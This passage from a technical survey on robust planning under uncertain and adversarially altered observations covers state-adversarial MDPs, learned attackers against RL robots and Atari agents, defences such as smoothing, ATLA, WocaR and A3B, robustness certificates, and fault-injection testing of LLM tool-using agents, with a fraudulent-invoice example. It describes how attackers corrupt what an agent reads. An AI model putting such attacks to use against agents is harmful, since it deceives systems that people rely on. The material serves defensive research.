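2. Compute an approximate policy for this model and simulate it 256 times, recording which actions it takes after which histories.
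3. Train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the history from step to step, to imitate these actions.
4. Group similar summaries together. Each group becomes a memory node, and the result is a finite-state controller.
5. Compute the controller's worst-case cost over the whole uncertainty set, and keep the controller if it is the best so far.
6. Use a linear program to choose a single model that is bad for this controller, and return to step 2.

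In step 5, nature may choose new probabilities at every visit and vary them with the agent's memory node. This makes it easy to compute an upper bound on the true worst-case cost. In step 6, however, nature must use the same probabilities at every visit, because the next policy has to be trained on an ordinary POMDP.

As the example with two signals showed, a policy that is optimal against one bad model may do badly against another. Repeating the loop exposes the network to new bad models as its weaknesses change, but each round is not guaranteed to improve the policy. The exact evaluation in step 5 is therefore important, because it lets the designer keep the best controller from up to 50 rounds.

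The algorithm was tested on an aircraft problem and three grid worlds, in which an agent avoids patrols, evades a pursuer or intercepts a target. The table compares it with a network trained only on the middle model, with its controller extracted the same way. Costs are worst-case medians over 20 runs, and lower is better. No policy can beat the robust cost in the last column, which assumes the agent can see the state.

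| Problem | States | Trained on pessimistic models | Trained on the middle model | State visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 102.95 | 105.91 | 94.24 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 20.19 | 18.83 | 18.05 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 37.96 | 36.64 | 31.19 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 79.71 | 110.47 | 16.99 |

Pessimistic training helped on Aircraft and helped greatly on Intercept, but training on the middle model gave slightly better results on the other two. Grouping the summaries differently lowered the cost to 18.51 on Avoid and 56.20 on Intercept. Galesloot and colleagues also tried domain randomization, which here meant drawing a random model from the set in each round. It did worse than pessimistic training on Aircraft and Intercept and very poorly on Avoid. These results suggest that pessimistic training is more reliable when the designer can't tell in advance which model will be hard, though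 a designer with time should train both ways and compare the worst-case costs.

Intercept is difficult because the agent has to gather information. The quick approximation used to produce the training examples assumes that the agent will see the state after one more step. An invoice agent trained this way would wait for free rather than pay for verification, because it expects to learn the truth either way. A better planner in step 2 might fix this but would take more computing time.

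The loop found better controllers than the convex method of Cubuktepe and colleagues on three of the four problems. On Aircraft, its median cost with the better grouping was 103.30, against 116.03 for a convex controller with three memory nodes. The convex method did better on Intercept with three nodes, but its results on all four problems were worse with nine nodes than with three. More memory can't make the best possible controller worse, so the extra variables probably led the solver to poorer local optima. In the spacecraft results, though, five nodes were better than one. This difference suggests trying several sizes.

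The loop is slower, taking between 42 minutes and three hours per problem, mostly on the exact evaluation. The convex method took between 15 and 105 minutes, although it could use several processor cores. The convex method has also handled far larger models, with 476,009 states compared with 13,552 for the loop. The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty, because memory nodes multiply that number and wide intervals slow the evaluation.

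### When the uncertainty is a list of models

A designer with a few complete models can assume that one of them holds throughout, without knowing which, as in the multi-environment MDPs described earlier. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) study the version with hidden states in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*. Their motivating example is protecting endangered birds, where experts disagree about how the system works and nobody knows which expert is right. The models share states, actions and observations but may differ in everything else. Methods that assume convex, rectangular sets and dynamic uncertainty would produce overly cautious policies here.

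They add the identity of the model to the hidden state, as a designer with a prior over the models would, but they let nature choose the prior. The problem becomes a single POMDP with an adversarial initial belief, and the agent can still learn from its observations which model it faces. They also prove that any such list of models can be rewritten so that the models differ only in their transitions and rewards, or only in their observations and rewards, without changing which policies are optimal.

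The earlier example of two checking tools, one of them corrupt, shows how the solution works. For a single invoice, three policies are enough:

| Policy | Tool A is corrupt | Tool B is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow tool A | −3.43 | 3.59 |
| Follow tool B | 3.59 | −3.43 |
| Escalate | −1 | −1 |

A linear program finds the mixture of rows that maximizes the lower of its two entries. In this example, the mixture follows each tool half the time and earns 0.08 in both columns. Under the worst prior, each tool is equally likely to be the corrupt one, and always following tool A also earns 0.08 on average. But that policy earns −3.43 if A is the corrupt tool. A designer who computed the worst prior and then used it in an ordinary POMDP solver could end up with this policy.

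For longer problems, each row is the value of a complete plan, and there are far too many plans to list. Bovy and colleagues (2025) therefore combine linear programming with heuristic search value iteration, an established POMDP method which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief and searches where the two are furthest apart. They ran the combined method on standard POMDP benchmarks extended to several environments. They also mention concurrent work on a closely related class of problems that uses subgradient descent, which improves a policy in small steps.

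In any list of models, the rewards must be on the same scale. If one expert measures losses in cents and another in euros, the worst case will mostly reflect the choice of units. The combined model also grows with the list. In the general construction, ten models with 1,000 states each become one with 20,010 states, so it helps to remove near-duplicates first.

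## Designing for observations that an adversary alters

The robust POMDPs of the previous section assume a limit on how often an observation can mislead the agent. A fraudster who can rewrite a tool's reports faces no such limit. They can look at each invoice and send whichever report would do the most damage.

### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP by giving each state s a set B(s) of states that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. At each step the adversary sees s and picks a state ŝ from B(s). The agent chooses its action from π(· | ŝ), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s, which the adversary cannot change. For example, if the adversary falsifies a car's GPS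 reading, the car may turn at the wrong point, but it still moves from its true position.

The adversary knows the agent's policy and always shows the same altered state ŝ for the same true state s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that such a fixed rule is an observation model, so an agent facing a known adversary is solving an ordinary POMDP. A state-adversarial MDP is therefore a kind of robust POMDP in which the adversary chooses the observation model.

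In an uncertain observation model, an interval for the checking tool's pass rate limits how often a fraud can get a "genuine" report. B(s) limits only which reports a fraud can get, so the adversary can send the worst of them every time.

Suppose the adversary chooses every report in the invoice example, and the agent pays when the tool returns "genuine" and escalates when it returns "fraudulent". The adversary then makes every report false, so the agent escalates every genuine invoice, for a reward of −1, and pays every fraudulent one, for a reward of −40. The policy is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−40) = −12.7 per invoice, which is worse than the −5 from paying every invoice without a check.

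Paying on "fraudulent" instead doesn't help, because the adversary can swap its reports too. Nor does randomizing. If the agent pays with probability g after "genuine" and f after "fraudulent", the adversary sends whichever report makes payment less likely for genuine invoices and more likely for frauds. The policy is then worth

−1 + 7.7 × min(g, f) − 11.7 × max(g, f)

which is highest when both probabilities are zero. The agent should ignore the report and escalate every invoice, for −1.

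This conclusion depends on what share of the reports the adversary controls. If it controls the reports on a random share of invoices and the tool works normally on the rest, following the tool is better than escalating when that share is below 28%.

### Attacking a fixed policy

Like nature in a robust MDP, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP once the agent's policy is fixed, except that its actions are now the states it may show. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the policy's worst-case value satisfies

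V(s) = min { Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] : ŝ in B(s) }

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. Repeated substitution converges, as in value iteration, so a designer with a small model can compute exactly how much damage the adversary can do. The adversary can do this much damage without randomizing or remembering the past.

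In larger problems, an attacker can find a strong attack with standard reinforcement learning and needs only to run the agent. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained such attackers against simulated robots controlled by policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). On Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward, the PPO policy scored 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack cut this to 268 by making the robot stop. The learned attack cut it to −872 by making the robot run backwards.

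### No single best policy

Unlike an ordinary MDP, a state-adversarial MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) show this with a three-state example. The states form a ring, and at each step the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state at any time.

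The best policy without an adversary moves in state 1, stays in the other two and earns 100. The same policy earns nothing against an adversary, which can always show the agent a state that calls for the wrong action. An agent that always stays, whatever it sees, earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, which it never leaves. Choosing the action by a coin flip at every step earns 50 from every state, and staying with probability 0.9 earns more than 60 from every state. No memoryless policy can be best from every state, because earning 100 from state 2 requires always staying, which earns nothing from state 1.

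Despite this result, a designer who knows where the agent starts can still look for the best policy from that state. Memory can also help a great deal. In this example, an agent that knows its starting state can track its own moves, ignore what the adversary shows it and earn the full 100.

### How much an attack can cost

An adversary can only do harm by changing what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues (2020) turn this into a bound on the loss, the difference between a policy's value without an adversary and its value under the worst one. From any starting state,

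loss ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |r|

where D is the total variation distance and max |r| is the largest reward or penalty in absolute value. If the agent chooses its actions with the same probabilities across each allowed set, the loss is zero.

The constant α is so large that the bound is rarely useful as a number. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore helps only when the action probabilities change by less than about 0.005. It also doesn't measure how good the policy is. An agent that escalates every invoice loses nothing to an adversary, but it also gives up the tool's benefits when there is no adversary. The bound is mainly useful for suggesting what to penalize in training.

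### Smoothing the policy

The first defence trains the agent to act similarly on similar observations. For each state s visited in training, the algorithm searches B(s) for the state ŝ at which the policy's actions differ most from those at s. It adds this difference, multiplied by a weight κ, to the training loss. For PPO, the penalty is the squared difference between the average actions at s and ŝ, scaled by the policy's randomness. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action and takes the best one, the penalty applies when some ŝ would make another action look better.

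Searching B(s) exactly is too slow for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues (2020) either used noisy gradient steps to find a bad ŝ or computed an upper limit on the difference over the whole set. They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and recorded the lowest score from several attacks. On Humanoid, ordinary PPO's score fell from 5,271 to 884 under attack, while the smoothed policy's fell from 6,624 to 6,074. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 lowered an ordinary DQN's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, while the smoothed DQN still scored 21.

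Smoothing did not lower the clean score (the score without an attack) on Humanoid, but it lowered it from 34 to 30 in Freeway. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that the clean score fell from 7,117 to 3,632. A large κ lowers the clean score further. At the highest κ they tried on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the clean score was 1,436, compared with 3,705 at a lower κ.

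A simpler defence, adversarial training, adds attacked observations to the training data. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) counts it among the most widely studied defences. But in the 2020 experiments, a Hopper policy that faced attacks in half its training steps scored 174 when tested without attacks, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

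### Training against a learned attacker

Smoothing deals with a network that overreacts to small changes, but a policy can also be fragile in itself. A route along the edge of a cliff is dangerous with any error in position, however smooth the network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) address this with ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which repeats two steps:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the attacker for a while with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the agent's losses.
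2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the agent on the observations that the attacker shows it.

In the second step the agent faces a POMDP, so memory should help. In a small grid world, a POMDP solver found a finite-state controller with eight memory nodes that almost eliminated the effect of a fixed attacker. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent network instead. The table gives each policy's clean score, then its lowest score across six types of attack. They trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness.

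| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothing | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

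The combination was the most robust on all four robots, which supports the idea that smoothing and ATLA fix different weaknesses. It reduced the clean score by 14% on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and by 6% on Ant, and slightly raised it on Hopper. Memory alone did not protect against attacks. On HalfCheetah, the score of a recurrent policy trained without an attacker fell to −886 under attack.

These scores are several years old, and later work has concentrated on how much computation this kind of training takes and how stable it is. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that alternating between training the agent and the attacker doubles the number of training steps. Their method avoids the attacker's extra steps by using the agent's value estimates. For a fixed policy, the attacker's value is the agent's value with the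 sign reversed, so these estimates already indicate which observation would hurt the agent most. The method penalizes the attacker for straying from a chosen distribution of perturbations instead of setting a hard limit on it. Unlike ATLA, it can also learn from stored experience.

The attacker's strength during training also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of perturbations compound over a run, so an attacker that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Training against an attacker that is too weak, however, doesn't make the agent robust. In the invoice example, an agent trained against a fraudster who controls every report would learn only to escalate.

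### Training on the worst-case value

Nakanishi and colleagues give an example of a choice that smoothing alone would miss. An agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. To choose well, the agent must account for how bad a later mistake would be.

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning; Liang et al., 2022) estimates this effect without training an attacker. For each state, it finds the actions an attacker could trigger by altering the observation within the allowed set. It then learns a second value function for the case where the agent takes the worst of these actions at every later step. Training maximizes a mixture of this worst-case value and the ordinary one. The narrow bridge would have a low worst-case value because a single wrong step there is fatal.

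*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) tested WocaR on the same robots against PA-AD, a strong attack that learns which way to push the agent's actions and then finds an observation that does so. On HalfCheetah, WocaR scored 5,220 without an attack and 4,148 under PA-AD, while ordinary PPO scored 5,794 and −388. On Hopper, WocaR reduced the score without an attack by 24%. In a highway driving simulator, WocaR's score fell from 21.5 to 6.2 under an attack, while ordinary PPO, which has no defence, scored 13.6 under the same attack.

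WocaR also depends on knowing the size of the perturbations. In Pong, it kept a perfect score when the attack could change pixels by one brightness level, but scored −21 when the limit was 15 levels. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, it scored about 21 at the 15-level limit. Sun and Zheng (2024) found in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that the agent had learned to walk forward whatever it saw. This policy is robust because it ignores its observations, like an agent that escalates every invoice.

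### Acting on a belief about the true state

The methods so far mostly treat the observation as the state. The fourth defence has the agent infer which true states could have produced the observation. In Sun and Zheng's method, the agent keeps a set of possible states rather than a probability for each. Suppose a robot on a line sees position 10, and the adversary can shift readings by at most 2. The true position is then between 8 and 12, and after one step to the right it is between 9 and 13. If the next reading is 14, the true position must also be between 12 and 16, so only 12 and 13 remain. The robot then takes the action with the highest worst-case value over these two positions.

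This set is too hard to compute in large problems, so a recurrent network samples likely states instead. In a grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, the resulting policy scored 163 without an attack and 177 under PA-AD with a large limit, while an ordinary DQN scored 157 and −36. The policy's small rise under attack is probably noise, since each figure averages ten runs. Against a different attack, the full method scored 176, compared with 46 when using the belief without the worst case and −71 when choosing the best worst-case action without the belief.

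For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replace the recurrent network with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. It turns the altered screen into several plausible clean ones, and the agent plans for the worst of them. When the PA-AD attack could change each pixel by up to 15 brightness levels, this method scored about 19 in Pong, while smoothing and WocaR scored −20 and −21. The score without an attack dropped from 21 to 19.9, or to 20.8 with a faster diffusion model.

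Nearly all of this protection came from cleaning the image, which scored 18.8 without worst-case planning. Cleaning works because random-looking noise produces screens that the game could never show. An attacker who drew the ball convincingly in the wrong place would be much harder to stop. Research on image classifiers gives further reasons for caution. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes concerns that the randomness in diffusion models hides weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, making the defence look stronger than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original input and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction.

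Belaire and colleagues assign probabilities to the possible true states by reasoning about the attacker. A3B, the more elaborate version of their algorithm, simulates the most damaging attack from each state near the observation. If that attack would have changed the agent's actions far more than the actual observation does, the attacker probably wouldn't have chosen this observation, so the state gets a lower weight. The weights are fairly cautious, because no state can get more than 2.7 times the weight of another if the simulated attack really is the worst one.

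During training, A3B compares the reward the agent would get if the observation were true with the reward it expects under this belief. It adds up these differences over future steps to estimate how much reward the agent loses to the deception. This estimate is called the adversarial counterfactual error, and PPO maximizes the ordinary return minus a multiple of it. The table gives clean scores, then scores under PA-AD.

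| Robot | Ordinary PPO | WocaR | A3B | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 / 167 | 3,136 / 2,387 | 3,766 / 2,580 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 / 427 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 / −388 | 5,220 / 4,148 | 5,538 / 4,478 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,620 / −121 | 5,421 / 2,779 | 5,580 / 3,205 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

A3B was more robust than WocaR on every robot and never reduced the clean score by more than 9%. In the highway simulator, attacks lowered its score only slightly, from 23.8 to 22.6 at worst.

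Protected, a 2024 method by Liu and coauthors, did better under attack on three of the four robots. It trains several policies, then takes 800 complete runs to learn which one works best against the attacker it faces. Belaire and colleagues rule this out for self-driving cars, since a car can't learn from a series of crashes. An agent that handles thousands of small invoices might be able to use it, provided the fraudster doesn't change tactics faster than the agent learns.

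Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the size of the perturbations and the amount of training given to the attacker vary. A score under attack is also only an upper limit on the worst case, as a better attacker might push it lower. (Certificates, which the next section covers, give lower limits.)

### What counts as a small change

All these experiments define B(s) by distance. The adversary may change each number in the observation by at most ε, after the numbers are rescaled to be comparable. This definition suits many sensors. If a GPS receiver is accurate to within five metres, the designer can work out ε from its specification, and two positions five metres apart usually call for similar actions. Where they don't, as at the edge of a cliff, the designer can at least identify the danger from the map.

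Text has no comparable measure of distance. Inserting "not" before "approved" adds four characters, counting the space, and reverses the right action, while a paraphrase may change nearly every character without changing the right action. A policy smoothed over small edits would learn to treat "approved" and "not approved" alike. Measuring distance between the vectors that a language model uses to represent text doesn't solve the problem either. Most vectors near a given text's vector don't correspond to any text, and an attacker who can write a tool's output has no reason to stay close to the original.

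Cleaning the observation doesn't carry over well to text either. A forged report that reads "genuine" is identical to an honest one, so a purifier has nothing to remove. Text is closer in this respect to Sun and Zheng's grid world, where most altered positions are still valid, than to a noisy Atari screen. Text can also contain instructions to the agent, as in prompt injection, which a later section covers.

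However, the definition of a state-adversarial MDP allows B(s) to be any set, so the designer can base it on access instead of distance, listing the fields an attacker can write and allowing any content in them. For an invoice agent, this might mean that the supplier's message can contain anything, while the amount in the company's own purchase order stays fixed. If the attacker can write everything the agent reads, the designer again gets −12.7 for trusting the report and −1 for ignoring it.

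## Measuring how much observation error a finished policy tolerates

Robust planning starts from a range of possible error and looks for a policy. Many designers instead already have a policy, perhaps written by hand, but don't know how wrong its sensors or tools might be. They can ask how much error the policy tolerates before its value falls below an acceptable minimum. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) call this the policy observation robustness problem in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*.

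### The largest tolerable deviation

The designer supplies a policy in the form of a finite-state controller, a nominal observation model and the largest acceptable loss in value. Each observation probability may rise or fall by at most d, as long as the probabilities for each state and action still add up to one. The policy's tolerance is the largest d for which no permitted model causes more than the acceptable loss.

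In the invoice example, the worst case for an agent that follows the tool's reports is that the tool passes fewer genuine invoices and more frauds. The pass rates become 0.9 − d and 0.2 + d. With the earlier costs of 11 for a flagged genuine invoice and 39 for a passed fraud, the policy is worth

3.59 − (0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 39) d = 3.59 − 19.4d

This value stays at or above −1, the value of escalating every invoice, until d reaches 4.59/19.4, or about 0.237. At that point the tool passes 66% of genuine invoices and 44% of fraudulent ones.

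Most policies have no such formula, but a search works for all of them. Every model that is permitted at d = 0.1 is also permitted at d = 0.2, so the worst-case value can only fall or stay the same as d grows. Kraske and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Interval Search, therefore uses bisection. It checks d = 0 and d = 1, then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range:

| d tested | Worst-case value | At least −1? | Remaining range |
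|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.11 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −1.26 | No | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 1.17 | Yes | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | −0.05 | Yes | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.2188 | −0.65 | Yes | 0.2188 to 0.25 |

After 24 tests, the range is narrower than 10⁻⁷, the precision Kraske and colleagues used. The algorithm returns the lower end of the range, which has passed the test.

The tolerance also determines how much auditing is enough. The earlier audit of 50 invoices of each kind left each pass rate uncertain by about 0.19, which is within the tolerance of 0.237. By the same calculation, 35 of each kind would have been enough if the observed rates had been the same.

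A deviation can't create an observation that the nominal model rules out, so if the nominal tool never times out, the 0.237 doesn't cover timeouts. A single d also doesn't show which probabilities matter most. For example, the invoice policy tolerates an error of 0.39 if only the pass rate for frauds is in doubt.

### Fixed and history-dependent errors

The tolerance depends on whether nature commits to one observation model (static uncertainty) or can vary the error with the history (dynamic uncertainty).

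Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference between fixed and history-dependent observation errors with a rover that must decide whether to cross a sandy corridor. The rover can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures size first, then texture, and may misread either. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. It will still enter the corridor if it reads the size correctly and then misreads the texture as smooth, or if it misreads the size as small and then reads the texture correctly. A history-dependent error rate for texture can make the harmful reading more likely in both cases, but a fixed one can't. For an acceptable loss of 10%, the rover's policy tolerates a fixed deviation of 0.108 and a history-dependent one of 0.101.

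The history-dependent tolerance is never larger than the fixed one, so it is also safe to use when errors are fixed. It is also much easier to compute. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, but a finite-state controller's future actions depend only on its current memory node and later observations. Kraske and colleagues prove that, as a result, letting nature's choices depend on more of the history than the current node does not make the worst case any worse. They combine states and nodes into an interval Markov chain, a process without decisions whose transition probabilities lie in intervals, and compute its worst-case value in polynomial time.

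As in the earlier two-step invoice model, each step of this chain draws the new state before the observation, so nature cannot change the known transition probabilities.

With fixed errors, the same unknown probability can appear at many points in the chain, and it must have the same value at all of them. Checking a single d is then NP-hard and takes at most exponential time in the number of unknown probabilities. The table shows how long the search took on two standard problems. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. In Tiger, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors.

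| Problem | States | History-dependent errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 801 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid | 6,273 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8 × 8 grid | 16,385 | 1,844 s | Not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 0.013 s | Out of memory |

The times are only roughly comparable because the two versions evaluated some policies over different horizons. The largest chain had about 1.5 million states. With fixed errors, a 14-state problem where ten unknown probabilities affected the result could be harder than a 6,273-state problem where only two did. In many of the problems that Kraske and colleagues tried, the two versions gave very close answers. A designer should start with the history-dependent version and try the fixed-error version only if the tolerance comes out too low.

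### What the tolerance reveals about a policy

Tolerances vary widely between problems. With a 5% loss allowed, the Tiger policy tolerated a deviation of 0.003, while the policy for the 5 × 5 RockSample grid tolerated 0.14. Even the worst possible sensor reduced the RockSample policy's value by no more than 35%.

In a fuller version of the rover problem, a 20% loss corresponded to a deviation of 0.2. Kraske and colleagues simulated the worst case 10,000 times to see where the loss came from. When the corridor was passable, the rover took the long way round more often but still arrived. Nearly all the loss came from runs in which it entered an impassable corridor.

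In a medical example, a cancer screening policy was designed for a test that misses 20% of early cancers and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy patients. The policy was worth 98.5 quality-adjusted life years, and even the least accurate test possible would reduce this by at most about 48. Kraske and colleagues explain that the loss is limited because the policy earns a life year for each of the four or more periods it waits before testing, and because only 0.12% of patients have a cancer that would progress to death if untreated.

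Measuring tolerance can also distinguish between policies that look equally good under their nominal models. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting machine parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with 90%. Both accepted about one in 100 faulty parts, but the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error before exceeding a given limit on accepted faulty parts.

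For the invoice agent, the earlier policy of paying only after two "genuine" reports raises the tolerance from 0.237 to 0.293 if the errors are independent. But tolerance alone is a poor target, because an agent that escalates every invoice has a tolerance of 1.

### Certificates for learned policies

Robust Interval Search needs a table of observation probabilities and a policy with a modest number of memory nodes. A neural network that plays a game from screen images has neither. For such policies, researchers use randomized smoothing (a different technique from the smoothing in the previous section), which adds random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. If the noise is large compared with an attacker's changes, the noisy versions of the altered and unaltered observations look much the same, which limits how far the attack can change the results.

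Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a guarantee on the total reward of an episode. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let B be the attacker's budget, the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the episode. If the noisy policy reaches a given score with probability p when there is no attack, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

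Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, a policy that wins 95% of its games is certain to win at least 74% if B equals σ, but only 36% if B is twice σ.

The attacker may see everything that has happened so far and save its budget for critical moments. The proof shows that no such strategy can reduce the probability below the bound for an attacker that spends its whole budget on one number in the first observation. The policy may change some of its actions under attack, as long as the total reward stays high enough.

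In practice, Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 episodes per setting and used a lower limit with 95% confidence. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and in a one-round version of Pong, the guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack. The guarantees did not extend to full games of Pong, partly because an attacker who can make a change of size ε at each of H steps has a total budget of ε√H, which grows with the length of the game.

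Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, assume this kind of attacker, with a separate limit ε at every step, and offer three main kinds of guarantee:

- **The action in one state.** They average the network's action values over many noisy copies of the observation. The larger the gap between the best action and the runner-up, the larger the change that cannot alter the choice. This guarantees that the action stays the same, even if it was a bad one.
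- **A percentile of the return.** With σ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy policy's returns without one.
- **The lowest possible return.** A tree search follows every action that an attacker could trigger at each step and takes the worst result. It works only in deterministic environments, and the tree can grow very quickly.

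In tests of nine training methods, policies for Freeway had much stronger guarantees than policies for Pong. In Pong, the tree search gave useful guarantees only for small attacks. Some policies with the same score under attack had very different guarantees, so testing against one attack can miss differences between policies.

All the guarantees apply to the policy with noise or averaging added, which may perform worse than the original. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding the noise reduced the success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The designers therefore deployed the policies without noise and treated the certificate as a check on smoothness rather than a guarantee for the deployed system.

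Later work has mostly tightened or extended these bounds. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on average reward directly by optimization and covers other measures of an attack's size, including the number of altered entries. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to have a large certified radius and reports guaranteed returns up to twice those of earlier methods. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends the guarantees to objectives that penalize variable returns. Risk-averse training improved its guarantees until the policies became too cautious.

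Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning, however, for a report that reads "genuine" or "fraudulent".

### Agents that can only be sampled

For an agent without a known model or a suitable form of noise, such as one that reads text, the designer can inject faults and measure what happens:

1. Choose the types of fault, the largest acceptable loss and a rising series of fault rates. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for example, defines a light, a medium and a heavy level, in which up to 10%, 20% and 30% of tool calls fail.
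2. At each rate, run every task twice from the same starting point, once clean and once with faults. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses such pairs to estimate the effect of a wrong but validly formatted argument in a tool call.
3. Calculate the loss for each pair, then the average loss and its 95% confidence interval.
4. Move to the next rate only if the whole interval lies below the acceptable loss. Report the last rate that passed.

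Bisection is a poor choice here because performance under one particular fault can improve as the error rate rises, even though the worst-case value over a growing set can't. For example, an agent may stop using a tool that fails constantly but still trust one that fails occasionally. Testing rates from lowest to highest and stopping at the first rate that fails the test also controls the risk of a false pass, because an unacceptable rate can pass only if the first unacceptable rate in the series does.

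The table shows the expected results for the invoice agent with 1,000 pairs at each rate. The acceptable loss is 4.59, which would lower the agent's value to −1. In one test, a fault reverses the tool's report, whether or not it was correct. In the other, a fault always produces a false report.

| Share of reports with a fault | Loss from reversed reports | Loss from false reports |
|---|---|---|
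| 0.1 | 1.32 ± 0.45 | 1.63 ± 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 2.64 ± 0.62 | 3.26 ± 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 3.95 ± 0.75 | 4.89 ± 0.65 |

With reversed reports, the true loss at a rate of 0.3 is acceptable, but the interval extends to 4.70, so the test fails. About 2,000 pairs would normally be enough to pass. At a rate of 0.2, using separate sets of clean and faulty runs instead of pairs would require about 3.5 times as many episodes for the same precision.

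Language models can respond differently to the same input, so designers often repeat each task, but the repeats are not independent evidence about new tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which standard errors that account for repeats were more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions. A designer can get the interval by resampling whole tasks, with all their repeats.

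The result estimates tolerance only for the faults tested and does not bound it for all faults. With unlimited data, the invoice agent would tolerate reversed reports on 35% of invoices, compared with the earlier limit of 28% for false reports. If the faulty tool instead returned "genuine" for everything, the limit would be 53%. A designer who tested only that fault would greatly overestimate what the agent could withstand from a fraudster.

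The choice of faults matters more than the number of episodes. *AgentPerturb* (2026) varied where and how it altered an agent's information, and found that the location made more difference. This suggests testing every input channel before trying many kinds of corruption in one. The paper injected each family of faults separately, so its results do not cover combinations, such as a false report during an outage.

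The designer should also record whether the agent had a chance to discover the error. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that the results of later tool calls may contradict an injected fault in one run but not in another, even if the final outcome is the same. For example, an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice after a false report had a chance to catch the error if it read a supplier record listing the account as closed before it paid.

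## Modelling an LLM agent that relies on tool outputs

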